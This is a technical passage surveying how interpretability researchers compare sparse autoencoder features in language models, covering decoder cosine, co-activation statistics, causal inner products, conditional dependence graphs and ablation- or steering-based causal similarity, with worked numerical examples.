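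Decoder cosine is a rougher guide to meaning. Zhang and Wang had a language model explain each feature from the text that activated the feature most strongly, then measured how similar the explanations were. Across 95,206 pairs of features from 136 dictionaries, the rank correlation between decoder cosine and explanation similarity was 0.42. The correlation was positive in 130 of the 136 dictionaries, so the relationship is real. Still, many pairs with similar directions have less similar explanations than pairs whose directions are further apart.

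### What the directions leave out

Decoder cosine does not measure whether, when or how strongly a feature fires. A feature that never fires still has a decoder direction and can appear to match another, which is why Zhang and Wang drop such features before counting duplicates. Two features with the same direction score 1 even if one typically fires at a strength of 50 and the other at 0.5.

Zhang and Wang describe two features that have similar decoder directions and similar steering effects but rarely fire together. The features come from a dictionary of about 65,000 for Pythia-160M, a small research model. One fires on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". The cosine between their decoder directions is 0.74. In a sample of text, the first fired 316 times, the second 57 times, and both together only 7 times. Zhang and Wang then added each direction to the model's activations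 on 18 prompts where neither feature was active. On average, the two directions raised the score of the word "aim" by 0.56 and 0.61, and the cosine between their effects was 0.94.

They call this pattern feature sharding, and the invented features A and B also fit it. Someone tracing how the model handles dollar amounts would find a different feature in news reports than in contracts, and might attribute the behaviour to the kind of document. In a wider sample of pairs with similar decoder directions, the two features fired at largely separate positions in 21.5 per cent of pairs, and one fired mostly where the other did in another 15.3 per cent.

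Leask and colleagues found close agreement between directions and firing, but they compared features from two different dictionaries. Each dictionary can have its own copy of a feature, and both copies can fire on the same inputs. Within one dictionary, two copies that fired together would use two active features to write one direction, which the sparsity penalty discourages. Features in one dictionary that write the same direction are therefore more likely to have divided the inputs between them. For this reason, the figure of 0.87 should not be used to judge whether two features of the same dictionary are interchangeable.

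Decoder cosine also cannot show which part of a direction the later layers use. Any direction d_j that has a cosine of c with d_i can be split into a shared part and a differing part:

d_j = c d_i + √(1 − c²) e

Here e has length 1 and is at right angles to d_i. If g is the direction to which a later component of the model is most sensitive, that component's response to a small push along d_j is proportional to

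g · d_j = c (g · d_i) + √(1 − c²) (g · e)

The cosine determines c but not g. At a cosine of 0.9, the differing part still has a weight of 0.44, so a component three times as sensitive to e as to d_i responds more to what the features do not share than to what they share, and even nearly parallel directions can have opposite effects on it.

### Encoder and decoder directions

Zhang and Wang found that the median angle between a feature's encoder vector and its decoder direction ranged from 24 to 50 degrees (cosines of 0.91 to 0.64) across families of sparse autoencoders. Comparing two features by their encoders can therefore give a different answer from comparing them by their decoders. Among pairs with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7, the average encoder cosine was 0.43 for the quarter of features that account for the most activation and 0.66 for the rest.

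Zhang and Wang make a good argument for using decoders to search for duplicates. If two features had the same encoder vector and bias, they would always fire together at the same strength. Training could replace them with a single feature whose decoder vector is d_i + d_j, which gives the same reconstruction with fewer active features. Training therefore tends to remove duplicate encoders, but duplicate decoders can survive if their features fire at different times.

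Their second argument, that sparsity shapes the encoder more than meaning does, is weaker. Activations cluster around an average direction, so they conclude that encoder vectors must be nearly at right angles to it, since otherwise the features would fire on almost every input. But a strongly negative bias could also keep a feature from firing too often. The measured angles are also inconclusive. The median angle to the average activation is 88 to 93 degrees for encoder vectors and 90 to 94 degrees for decoder directions, but random directions in 768 dimensions would typically be within about two degrees of 90.

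The encoder vector and the decoder direction also behave differently when the activations' coordinates change. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) distinguishes reading directions, which read from an activation a through a dot product w · a, from writing directions, which are added to it. If every activation is multiplied by an invertible matrix A, a writing direction d, such as the decoder's, becomes Ad, but a reading direction w, such as the encoder's, has to become (A⁻¹)ᵀw to keep the dot product the same.

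The writing directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0, as do two reading directions with the same entries. Stretching the first axis by a factor of three changes the writing directions to (3, 1) and (3, −1), whose cosine is 0.8. The reading directions become (1/3, 1) and (1/3, −1), whose cosine is −0.8, which keeps every reading, and anything computed from the readings, unchanged. Only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling are certain to preserve all the cosines.

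### Is the ordinary dot product the right one?

If a change of coordinates can move a cosine from 0 to 0.8 without changing what the model computes, the raw cosine may not describe the model at all. How serious this is depends on where the directions come from. Yao and colleagues show that in ordinary attention, the query and key vectors can undergo any invertible change of coordinates without affecting the output, provided the two changes cancel. A cosine between two keys therefore describes a particular set of weights rather than the function the model computes.

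Those changes do not affect the residual stream, where many researchers train their dictionaries. Most transformers also rescale each activation by its overall size before a block uses it, and stretching one axis would alter that rescaling. As Yao and colleagues note, only rotations and reflections preserve a sparse autoencoder's squared error for every possible error. The ordinary dot product is therefore the natural choice for studying what a feature contributes to the reconstruction, though it may be wrong for studying what later layers do with that contribution.

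*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) raises the problem for the model's last step. The score for each possible next word y is the dot product of the final activation with that word's output vector γ(y). Here too, a change to the output vectors can cancel any invertible change to the activations. Training the model to predict words therefore cannot favour one inner product (a rule, such as the dot product, that defines lengths and angles) over another.

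Their remedy is to choose an inner product based on meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely without the other. English or French and male or female are separable, because all four combinations exist: "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". English or French and English or Russian are not. A causal inner product is one that makes the directions of separable concepts orthogonal, meaning that their inner product is 0. To find one, Park and colleagues assume that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing the value of one concept reveals little about the value of a separable one. That leads to

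⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀ Σ⁻¹ γ′

where γ and γ′ are differences between output vectors, such as "queen" minus "king", and Σ is the covariance of the output vectors over the vocabulary. The choice is not unique. The conditions leave one free number for each dimension, and Park and colleagues set them all to 1 while acknowledging that they have no principle for doing so.

Decoder directions are added to activations, so they need the matching formula for that space, which has Σ in place of its inverse:

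causal cosine(i, j) = d_iᵀ Σ d_j / √(d_iᵀ Σ d_i × d_jᵀ Σ d_j)

Adding d_i to the final activation changes the score of word y by d_i · γ(y). The causal cosine is the correlation, over the whole vocabulary, between the changes that the two features make. In the two-dimensional example, if the output vectors vary nine times as much along the first axis as along the second, the two directions have an ordinary cosine of 0 but a causal cosine of 0.8. The causal cosine therefore compares effects on the output when the dictionary is trained at the end of the model, but for earlier layers it leaves out what the blocks in between do.

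The evidence for the causal inner product is mixed. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) examines 28 contrasts between pairs of languages in three multilingual models and finds that the contrasts are largely separable under the causal inner product. But Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, object that this kind of orthogonality is trivial in high-dimensional spaces and appears even where it should not. The chance baseline supports their objection, because random directions are nearly orthogonal. A value near 0 is therefore weak evidence that two concepts are independent, whichever inner product is used.

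Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, tested whether the causal inner product helps to carry a concept's direction from one language to another. Across 17 models and four pairs of languages, they compared a plain rotation with one computed after rescaling by the covariance. The rescaled version did better than the plain one in 50.3 per cent of cases, which is about chance. A control that stretched by the same amounts along randomly chosen axes did so in 51.0 per cent, so the particular axes gave no detectable benefit. However, the researchers used the inverse covariance on directions taken from activations, where the theory calls for the covariance itself. Their result is therefore stronger evidence against that use of the formula than against the theory.

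Their findings also suggest that the choice of inner product could matter a great deal for dictionaries. They picked the features that responded most to 27 concepts, such as male/female and country/capital, from dictionaries for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. The decoder directions of these features leaned towards the axes along which the output vectors vary least. In Gemma 2, the output vectors vary about 160,000 times as much along the strongest axis as along the weakest. The causal cosine of two such features could depend mostly on a small part of each direction, whereas the ordinary cosine gives every axis the same weight.

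### Clusters of directions

Clustering can find families of related features that pairwise comparisons can miss. HDBSCAN is a clustering algorithm that groups points in dense regions and labels the others as noise. On decoder directions from GPT-2 small, with cosine as the measure of closeness, it grouped 17 features for compass directions and, in another layer, eight features for days of the week and "yesterday". It also grouped five features for different uses of the word "side", so nearby directions can reflect a shared word instead of a shared concept. HDBSCAN grouped at most about 35 per cent of the features in any layer of GPT-2 small and fewer than 10 per cent in any layer of Gemma 2 2B, so it cannot sort a whole dictionary.

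The days of the week are also central to an argument in Mendel's (2024) *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*. In its simplest form, superposition implies that it doesn't matter which features overlap, as long as all the directions are nearly at right angles. Mendel imagines a copy of an activation space with the same features firing on the same inputs, but with random feature directions. He argues that the copy would lack information that the model can use. In real models, the days of the week lie on a circle in calendar order, and features that split from a common parent stay close together. A list of features and the inputs on which they fire explains neither fact.

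One reply to Mendel's essay points out that the cosines between all pairs of features determine their whole arrangement, except for its rotation. A version of superposition that allowed any pattern of cosines would therefore fit the circle, but it would assume the structure that needs explaining. Mendel's argument counts against the version in which the pattern is arbitrary. It also means that cosines far too low to indicate a duplicate may still reflect a relation between concepts, although a single cosine is not enough to determine whether that relation is an order, a hierarchy or a shared word.

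It is less clear how common such structure is. Engels and colleagues, who found the circles of days and months, grouped features by decoder cosine and inspected the clusters by eye. In a comment on the essay, one of them writes that among some 2,000 clusters from the language model Mistral 7B, only the days and months were clearly interesting. Grouping features by how often they fired together produced no interesting clusters in their experiments. They saw the circle by rebuilding the model's activations from only the features in a cluster and plotting the results, not by looking at decoder directions alone. According to another reply, the order of the days is much less obvious in the decoder directions themselves, and each of these features tends to fire on several days, at different strengths.

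## Comparing when features fire

Co-activation measures depend only on when features fire, which decoder cosine leaves out. To compute one, a researcher runs the model over a collection of text and records how strongly each feature fires at every token. The simplest measures use only whether each feature fired in a given window, which can be a single token or a longer stretch such as a paragraph.

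### Counting coincidences

For two features i and j, every window belongs to one cell of a two-by-two table:

| | j fires | j is silent |
|---|---|---|
| i fires | n_11 | n_10 |
| i is silent | n_01 | n_00 |

Let n_i = n_11 + n_10 be the number of windows in which i fires, n_j = n_11 + n_01 the number in which j fires, and N the total number of windows. Five common measures are

Jaccard = n_11 / (n_i + n_j − n_11)

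Dice = 2 n_11 / (n_i + n_j)

overlap = n_11 / min(n_i, n_j)

simple matching = (n_11 + n_00) / N

phi = (n_11 n_00 − n_10 n_01) / √(n_i (N − n_i) n_j (N − n_j))

Jaccard is the number of windows where both features fire divided by the number where at least one does. Dice equals 2J / (1 + J), where J is the Jaccard score, so it ranks pairs in the same order. Overlap is the share of the rarer feature's windows in which the other feature also fires. Simple matching counts every window on which the two features agree, including those where neither fires. Phi is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two lists of zeros and ones. It is 0 when the number of windows where both features fire is n_i n_j / N, the average for two unrelated features.

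The table below gives the scores of three pairs of features on 10,000 windows.

| Measure | 100 and 100 firings, 50 together | 100 and 5,000 firings, 50 together | 100 and 100 firings, none together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Dice | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Overlap | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Simple matching | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Phi | 0.49 | 0 | −0.01 |

The features in the first pair are strongly associated, since they fire together in 50 windows and chance would produce only one (100 × 100 / 10,000). The second pair has no association, because its more common feature fires in half of all windows and so will coincide with about half of any other feature's firings. Yet overlap is 0.50 for both pairs. The features in the third pair never fire together, but simple matching is still 0.98 because both are silent in 9,800 windows. Dictionary features are silent nearly all the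 time, so simple matching is close to useless for them.

Phi handles all three cases sensibly, but it can reach 1 only if both features fire equally often. A low value can therefore mean either a weak association or a specific feature nested inside a general one. Suppose a feature fires in 100 windows, all of them among the 1,000 where a more general feature fires. Overlap is 1, but phi is only 0.30 and Jaccard is 0.10. Computing overlap as well distinguishes nesting from weak association, unless the general feature is so common that high overlap would occur by chance.

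Ecologists have the same problem when they count how often two species share a site. Mainali, Slud and colleagues (2022), in *A better index for analysis of co-occurrence and similarity*, show that a given Jaccard, Dice or overlap score can mean attraction for one pair and avoidance for another, depending on how common the species are. For example, two features that each fire in 8,000 of 10,000 windows must coincide at least 6,000 times, so a Jaccard of 0.6 is the lowest they can get. For two features that each fire 100 times, 0.6 means 75 coincidences where chance predicts one. Mainali and colleagues recommend the log odds ratio, which is approximately

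log(n_11 n_00 / (n_10 n_01))

The log odds ratio is 5.3 for the first pair in the table, 0 for the second and minus infinity for the third. It is a poor way to find duplicates because it is plus infinity both for two features that always fire together and for a nested pair, in which one feature fires only when the other does.

Mutual information measures how much knowing whether one feature fired reduces uncertainty about whether the other did. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) divides it by √(H_i H_j), where H_i and H_j are the two features' uncertainties (entropies), and uses the result to sort a dictionary into 814 clusters. The three pairs in the table score 0.32, 0 and 0.002. Mutual information has no sign, so features that fire together less often than chance can in principle score as high as features that fire together more often. This hardly matters for rare features, because they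 would seldom fire together by chance anyway, so the absence of overlap carries almost no information.

### Using the firing strengths

Two measures use the strengths themselves. Write h̄_i for the mean strength of feature i over all windows, including those where it is 0, and s_i for its standard deviation. Then

Pearson correlation = mean of (h_i − h̄_i)(h_j − h̄_j) / (s_i s_j)

uncentred cosine = mean of h_i h_j / √(mean of h_i² × mean of h_j²)

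Suvorikova and colleagues use the cosine, which cannot be negative here because firing strengths are never negative. If every strength is 0 or 1, the Pearson correlation equals phi and the cosine is n_11 / √(n_i n_j). The cosines of the three pairs in the table are then 0.50, 0.07 and 0. The 0.07 is entirely due to chance, and two unrelated features that each fire half the time would score 0.5. Pearson subtracts each feature's mean, so the two measures nearly agree for rare features, whose means are close to 0, but Pearson is safer for common ones.

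Both measures should include the windows where only one of the features fires. *SharedSAE* (2026), which trains one dictionary for several language models, keeps these windows when it correlates a feature's strengths in two models, because a feature that fires in only one model is a real difference between the models. Without them, two features that coincide in 1 per cent of their firings could still have a correlation of 1.

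Strength-based scores can also give a few windows too much influence. Suppose two features each fire 100 times but fire together only once, both at strength 50, and all their other firings have strength 1. Their cosine similarity is 0.96, but their Jaccard similarity is 0.005. When a strength-based score and a binary one differ this much, it is worth reading the few strongest windows before trusting either.

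### Thresholds, windows and text

A binary measure needs a threshold above which a feature counts as firing. A threshold of zero treats a barely active feature the same as a strongly active one. Li and colleagues require a strength above 1. Since decoder directions have length 1, a fixed threshold requires the same minimum contribution from every feature, but it can miss a feature whose strengths are always low. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve, 2026) gives each feature its own threshold instead.

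Some evidence from a related method suggests that the choice of threshold matters. In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner grouped weight components from 20 small test networks in which the true groups were known. The components were not dictionary features, and the threshold applied to each component's estimated causal importance on an input. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, co-activation scored 0.976 at a threshold of 0.1 and 0.761 at a threshold of 0.01. Using the continuous values without a threshold scored 0.992. The drop at the lower threshold is uncertain because the confidence interval for its difference from the continuous version extends to zero.

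The length of the window often matters more. Two unrelated features that each fire on 1 per cent of tokens have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.005 when the window is one token. If their firings are scattered at random, each appears in 92 per cent of 256-token blocks, and their Jaccard similarity over blocks is 0.86. Real features tend to fire in bursts, which makes the effect smaller, but scores from different window lengths are still not comparable, and each length needs its own chance baseline.

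Window length also determines what kind of relation the score measures. Winnicki and colleagues computed Jaccard scores between features of Gemma 2 on a biology textbook, by sentence, paragraph, subchapter and chapter. A feature counts as present in a paragraph if it is present in any sentence of that paragraph, so longer windows connect features on the same topic even if they don't appear in the same sentence. They first removed features for punctuation, formatting and general textbook prose, partly by comparing the book with textbooks on history and geology, because these features would have connected to almost everything. The resulting map follows the book's chapters, but the filter favoured features concentrated in particular chapters, so this is weaker evidence than it seems.

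Fixed blocks have arbitrary edges. Two firings that are 250 tokens apart can count as a coincidence, while two on neighbouring tokens may not if a block ends between them. Neuroscientists have a measure that avoids this, the spike-time tiling coefficient, which places a window around each firing:

STTC = ½ [(P_i − T_j) / (1 − P_i T_j) + (P_j − T_i) / (1 − P_j T_i)]

The spike time tiling coefficient compares P_i, the share of cell i's firings that fall within a set distance of a firing of cell j, with T_j, the share of the whole recording within that distance of a firing of j. It averages 0 for two cells that fire randomly and independently, whatever their rates. *Acute DOI exposure drives cortical hyperexcitability and functional network remodeling* uses it alongside Pearson correlation to study a psychedelic drug's effect on the brain, because the drug changes firing rates and Pearson correlation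 on blocks of time is sensitive to them. The coefficient could be applied to features by measuring distance in tokens.

The choice of text can change a score even when the dictionaries stay the same. Suvorikova and colleagues trained five dictionaries on a very small language model and matched their features by firing cosine, once on stories about animals and once on stories about family. The average cosine between matched features was 0.49 on animals and 0.47 on family, and it was lower on family for all ten pairs of dictionaries. About a third of the difference came from changes in the cosines and the rest from changes in how much weight each feature carried. The effect is small and may not be general, since in three larger models, with ten dictionaries for each, the confidence intervals for the difference between topics included zero.

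Comparing rare features takes the most text. Two features that each fire once, in the same window, have a Jaccard and a phi of 1. If 1,000 features in a dictionary each fire once across 10,000 windows, they form about 500,000 pairs, and about 50 of those would score 1 by chance. *SharedSAE* therefore requires at least 10 firings from each feature before matching them, although the right minimum depends on the number of pairs.

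Showing that rare features avoid each other is even harder. The third pair in the table never fires together, but only one coincidence would be expected by chance, and two unrelated features would have none about 37 per cent of the time. For such extreme counts, Mainali and Slud (2025), in *CooccurrenceAffinity*, advise reporting a one-sided confidence interval instead of an infinite log odds ratio. For this pair, the 95 per cent interval excludes only odds ratios above about 3, so the two features could have a moderate positive association even though they never fired together in this sample.

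Limits on how many features may fire also affect co-activation. In a TopK dictionary, a feature stays silent if k others are stronger, even when its concept is present. Two concepts that often occur together in contexts with many other concepts may therefore have features that seldom fire together. Too tight a limit can also change the features themselves. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) shows this with five artificial features, one of which tends to occur with each of the other four. When a sparse autoencoder could use as many active features as the data contains, it learned all five correctly. With a lower limit, the directions it learned for the other four each included some of the first one's direction. When the first feature tended to be absent when the others were present, their directions included some of its opposite. Co-activation in the training text can therefore alter decoder directions,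 so agreement between co-activation and decoder similarity is not always independent evidence that features are related.

### Lobes in the dictionary

Li and colleagues tested whether features that fire together also write similar directions. They used a dictionary of about 16,000 features for the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, with an average of 41 features firing on each token. They ran the model on 50,000 documents from the Pile, a large public text collection, and split up to 1,024 tokens from each document into blocks of 256. They computed the five binary measures for every pair of features and used each measure to group the features into clusters, which they call lobes by analogy with the brain.

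Grouping the features into two lobes by phi produced one lobe that was most active on code and mathematics and another that was most active on English prose. With three lobes, the English lobe mostly split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers. All five measures produced a lobe for code and mathematics.

They compared these lobes with the decoder directions in two ways. First, they clustered the same features by decoder cosine and computed the adjusted mutual information between the two groupings, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groups. Then they trained a simple classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its decoder direction. Phi gave the best agreement on both tests. With phi, the mutual information was 954 standard deviations above its average for shuffled labels, and the classifier's accuracy was 74 standard deviations above its average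 for random directions.

Those figures show that the agreement is not due to chance, but they don't show that it is strong. A result's distance from chance in standard deviations depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the effect. For phi, it is roughly phi times √N. With 200,000 blocks, the most that 50,000 documents could supply here, a phi of 0.02 would be about nine standard deviations from chance, even though knowing whether one feature fired would barely help predict whether the other did.

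The effect is much smaller than the figure of 954 standard deviations suggests. In the first version of the paper by Li and colleagues, the plot with that figure has a scale of adjusted mutual information that ends at about 0.06. If the true score is near 0.06, the shuffled scores must have a standard deviation of only about 0.00006. A second plot, covering a wide range of cluster numbers, has a scale that ends at about 0.2. The two groupings are therefore related but far from interchangeable. The classifier found a stronger relation. Its accuracy, averaged over lobes so that a large lobe does not dominate, is plotted on a scale from 0.5, the result of guessing between two lobes, to about 0.8. A broad division such as code against prose can be visible in the decoder directions even if clustering by cosine divides the dictionary differently.

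Individual pairs of features with more similar decoder directions also have higher phi on average, though the trend is less clear at layer 0 than at layer 12. Some of this agreement could come from training, if the limit on active features was tight enough to mix the directions of features that fire together. Phi agreed best with decoder cosine in this comparison, but that doesn't make it the best measure of co-activation in general, since such agreement doesn't help someone who wants to know what decoder cosine misses.

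### Smaller groups that fire together

Lobes contain thousands of features, but co-activation can also pick out small groups. Clarke and colleagues (2024) linked features in the same layer by Jaccard score. Winnicki and colleagues describe the resulting graphs as containing tightly connected communities and hubs, in which one feature fires with many others. Clarke and colleagues distinguish compositional clusters, in which each feature supplies part of a combined meaning, from ambiguous clusters, in which the features stand for competing readings. In a compositional cluster, a feature for the number three and another for units of time might both fire on "three weeks". An ambiguous cluster might contain features for the two meanings of "bank", which fire together before the context has settled which one applies.

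A Jaccard score cannot distinguish two features that represent competing readings from two that represent parts of a composition, because both kinds of pair often fire together. Firing strengths might distinguish them, since one competing reading should weaken as the other strengthens, whereas parts of a composition need not. A negative correlation between the two features' firing strengths, measured only on windows where both fire, would suggest ambiguity, although competition for places in a TopK dictionary could also produce one.

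Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, tested whether groups of features found by co-activation can control a model's answers. They prompted Gemma 2 2B for facts such as China's capital and took the five strongest features at each token in each layer. They linked features in adjacent layers if their strengths had a Pearson correlation above 0.9 across the prompt's tokens, and dropped features that fire on more than 1 per cent of tokens in general text. Each remaining connected set of features became a candidate module. They chose modules for particular countries or relations mainly by the effect of ablating each candidate.

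Ablating the China module changed the model's most likely answers from Beijing to other capitals, such as Madrid and Warsaw. Ablating it while strengthening the Nigeria module produced Abuja. The table gives the share of attempts that produced the intended new answer.

| Task | Changing the country or word | Changing the relation | Changing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals, currencies and languages of countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
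| Translating words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Transforming verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

On the country task, using only the feature with the largest effect gave 83, 83 and 75 per cent, so the modules contained useful features that this baseline left out. The verb modules were also less specific, since ablating them reduced accuracy on the country task from 100 to 73 per cent.

These results show that the chosen modules affect the model's answers, but they are weaker evidence that co-activation is the way to find such modules. Deng and colleagues did not compare their modules with groups of the same size chosen by another method, such as decoder cosine or individual ablation effects. Correlation over one short prompt is also a crude measure, because any two features that fire only on the word "China" in that prompt will correlate strongly, even if one represents the country and the other represents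 proper nouns or words at the end of a sentence. Deng and colleagues used co-activation to get a short list of candidates, then relied heavily on ablations to identify the useful ones.

### Direct and indirect association

Two features can fire together more often than chance just because both depend on a third. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 windows come from legal documents, and a general legal feature fires in all of them. Two more specific features, for signatures and for interest rates, each fire in 100 legal windows and nowhere else. If they are independent within legal text, they should fire together in about 10 windows. If they were independent across the whole collection, they should do so in only about one. Phi across the collection is therefore about 0.09, even though the two features are unrelated within legal text.

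Partial correlation removes the part of an association that a third feature explains:

r_ij given k = (r_ij − r_ik r_jk) / √((1 − r_ik²)(1 − r_jk²))

The signature and interest-rate features each have a correlation of 0.30 with the general legal feature. The product of these two correlations, before rounding, equals the 0.09 correlation between the signature and interest-rate features, so their partial correlation controlling for the general legal feature is 0. The two features are associated only through the type of document.

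A dictionary has thousands of possible third features. In principle, a researcher could account for all of them at once by inverting the features' covariance matrix. *Introduction to correlation networks* (2023) explains that a zero in the inverse means that two variables have no linear association once all the others are known. Estimating the full inverse for a large dictionary would take a lot of data, so a practical method has to assume that most of its entries are zero. *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso* (2006) does this by predicting each variable from all the others, with a penalty that sets most of the prediction weights to exactly zero. The variables that keep a nonzero weight become the predicted variable's neighbours in a graph.

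*Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features* applies this method to dictionaries from Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models. To save computation, it first screens for plausible neighbours. It then repeats the estimate on resampled data and compares the links with those expected by chance. The resulting graphs are sparse and consist of small modules, many of which connect features with related meanings. They are stable under resampling, and neither decoder cosine nor raw correlation explains them well. Graphs from general web text and from a biology collection share some structure, but each also has links of its own, so the choice of text still matters after conditioning on other features.

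A link in such a graph does not prove that one feature influences another. The method can account only for features in the dictionary, so a topic that has no feature can still connect two unrelated features. Duplicates can cause links to be missed. If features A and A′ always fire together, A′ provides all the information A has about a third feature, so the penalty may keep only one of their links to it. It is therefore best to find duplicates with raw co-activation before using the conditional graph.

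### Substitutes, topics and effects

Co-activation finds only duplicates that fire together. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) looks for redundancy among sibling features, which share a parent in a hierarchy built from the dictionary. About 1,700 features in a dictionary for the image model CLIP, and about 700 in one for DINO, another image model, had a Jaccard similarity above 0.5 with their closest sibling. These pairs may be duplicates, but the paper notes that truly redundant features are hard to distinguish from very similar ones.

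This kind of search misses features that substitute for each other in different contexts. Every token-level measure of coincidence treats the invented features A and B as unrelated, although both stand for dollar amounts. The features for "the" and "whose" that Zhang and Wang studied have a Jaccard of only 0.02, despite their similar directions and steering effects. Comparing dictionaries of different sizes can help, because a single feature in one dictionary may overlap with several substitutes in another that don't overlap with each other. Suvorikova and colleagues show that when a feature splits this way, its firing cosine with each part is the square root of that part's share of its total squared strength. A feature that splits into four equal parts has a cosine of 0.5 with each of them, though the parts have cosines of 0 with one another.

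Another approach compares the contexts in which features fire. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (2026) represents each feature of a GPT-2 small dictionary as a graph of the tokens that often appear near where the feature fires strongly, then compares the graphs. Two features can be similar on this measure without ever firing together. For example, a feature for dollar amounts in news and one for dollar amounts in contracts would share the dollar sign, digits and words such as "million". The method grouped features for punctuation, for particular scripts and for code-like text in ways that clustering by decoder cosine did not. The paper presents it as a complement to existing measures.

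A shared topic causes the opposite mistake by making features with different meanings look alike. This is more likely with longer windows, since a chapter on the heart will activate features for blood, valves, exercise and Latin word roots. These links are useful for mapping topics but not for merging duplicates. Shortening the window to a single token removes many of them, but not the link between B and C, because the contract clauses that activate the legal-wording feature also contain the dollar amounts.

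Features B and C also make different next words more likely, which co-activation does not measure. Its formulas do not include decoder directions, so the score would be the same whether the two directions were identical, at right angles or opposite. Under the token-by-token definition of causal similarity, co-activation limits how similar the average effects of ablating two features can be, but a high score does not show that the effects are alike. Testing that requires changing the features and observing what the model does.

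## Comparing what features do to the model

Unlike decoder cosine and co-activation, causal similarity reflects how later layers use a feature. It also takes the most compute of the three, and its result depends on more choices.

### Recording and comparing effects

A researcher must choose which output to observe. Most use the logits, the scores the model assigns to possible next words. Others record a behaviour, such as how often the model refuses a request, or how strongly features in a later layer fire. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out that recording later features can reveal cases that decoder cosine misses, because several features can jointly switch on a later feature even if each has a low cosine with it.

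Write F(a) for the output when the activation is a. Ablating or steering with feature j then has one of these effects on input x:

ablation effect: e_j(x) = F(a(x) − h_j(x) d_j) − F(a(x))

steering effect: s_j(x) = F(a(x) + α d_j) − F(a(x))

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) also describes mean ablation, which replaces h_j(x) with a fixed reference value, such as the feature's average strength, instead of zero. Under mean ablation, a feature can have an effect even on inputs where it is inactive.

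If the output is the logits, each effect is a list with one number for every word in the vocabulary, and cosine is the usual way to compare two lists. Subtracting each list's mean first helps, because raising every logit by the same amount leaves the model's probabilities unchanged but would make two unrelated lists look alike. Comparing every pair in a dictionary of m features takes only m extra runs per input, because the comparisons can reuse the same lists.

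A cosine ignores the size of an effect. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, takes size into account by using an output error, with both totals running over all the test inputs:

output error = total of ‖e_j(x) − e_i(x)‖² / total of ‖e_i(x)‖² = 1 + r² − 2rs

Here s is the cosine between the two features' effects over all the inputs, and r is the overall size of the second feature's effects divided by that of the first. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. If the second feature's effects have the same direction as the first's but half the size, the pair just passes. No pair with a cosine below 0.87 can pass.

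Li applied this test to sparse autoencoders trained on the same layer of an image model but with different random initial weights, pairing their features by one-to-one matching on decoder cosine. Of 2,560 pairs in each setting, 12 per cent passed in layer 6 of DINOv2, 41 per cent in layer 11 of SigLIP, and 70 per cent in layer 11 of DINOv2 with a smaller dictionary. After Li shuffled the partners, none of 4,608 pairs passed. Li also copied a dictionary, keeping every decoder direction but moving the encoders to different features. All 640 pairs then had a decoder cosine of 1, but none passed. The effect of ablating a feature therefore depends heavily on when it fires, even if its direction is exactly right.

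### Three definitions of causal similarity

Researchers use "causal similarity" for at least three quantities. One compares the ablation effects of two features on the same natural inputs, and is the definition that Suvorikova and colleagues use:

shared-input similarity = mean of e_i(x) · e_j(x) / √(mean of ‖e_i(x)‖² × mean of ‖e_j(x)‖²)

Another averages each feature's effect over the inputs where that feature fires, then compares the averages:

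average-effect similarity = cosine of ē_i and ē_j, where ē_i is the mean of e_i(x) over inputs with h_i(x) > 0

The third forces both features on at the same inputs, whether or not they would naturally fire there:

forced similarity = mean of s_i(x) · s_j(x) / √(mean of ‖s_i(x)‖² × mean of ‖s_j(x)‖²)

Two features that write the same direction can still have a shared-input similarity of 0. In an invented example, feature A fires on dollar amounts in news reports and feature B fires on dollar amounts in contracts. Both write the direction u, but they never fire on the same token.

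Their average-effect similarity depends on how the later layers respond to u in the two kinds of document. Suppose that removing u from a news report lowers the scores of "million", "billion", "payable" and "per" by 2, 2, 0 and 0, while removing it from a contract lowers them by 0, 0, 2 and 2. If no other word's score changes in a large vocabulary, the similarity is about 0. If the effect depended less on context, the scores might fall by 2, 2, 1 and 1 in news reports and by 1, 1, 2 and 2 in contracts, giving a similarity of 0.8. If the later layers responded to u in the same way everywhere, the similarity would be 1.

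The forced similarity of A and B is always 1 because their directions are identical. A and D promote the same words but write different directions, u and w, so their forced similarity has to be measured. Later layers might process u and w alike in news reports but differently in a recipe.

Shared-input similarity shows whether removing either of two features would have the same effect on the model on each input. It suits features from different dictionaries because both can fire on the same token. It can miss features in the same dictionary that could substitute for each other but fire on different inputs, such as the features for "the" and "whose" that Zhang and Wang studied.

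Average-effect similarity can detect such substitutes, but averaging may cancel real effects. A feature that favours "he" in half its contexts and "she" in the other half could have an average effect close to zero. Forced similarity leaves out the encoder, so it can compare features that never fire together. However, it compares only their directions, not the complete features, so it gives the same score even if one feature never fires.

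### Cheaper approximations

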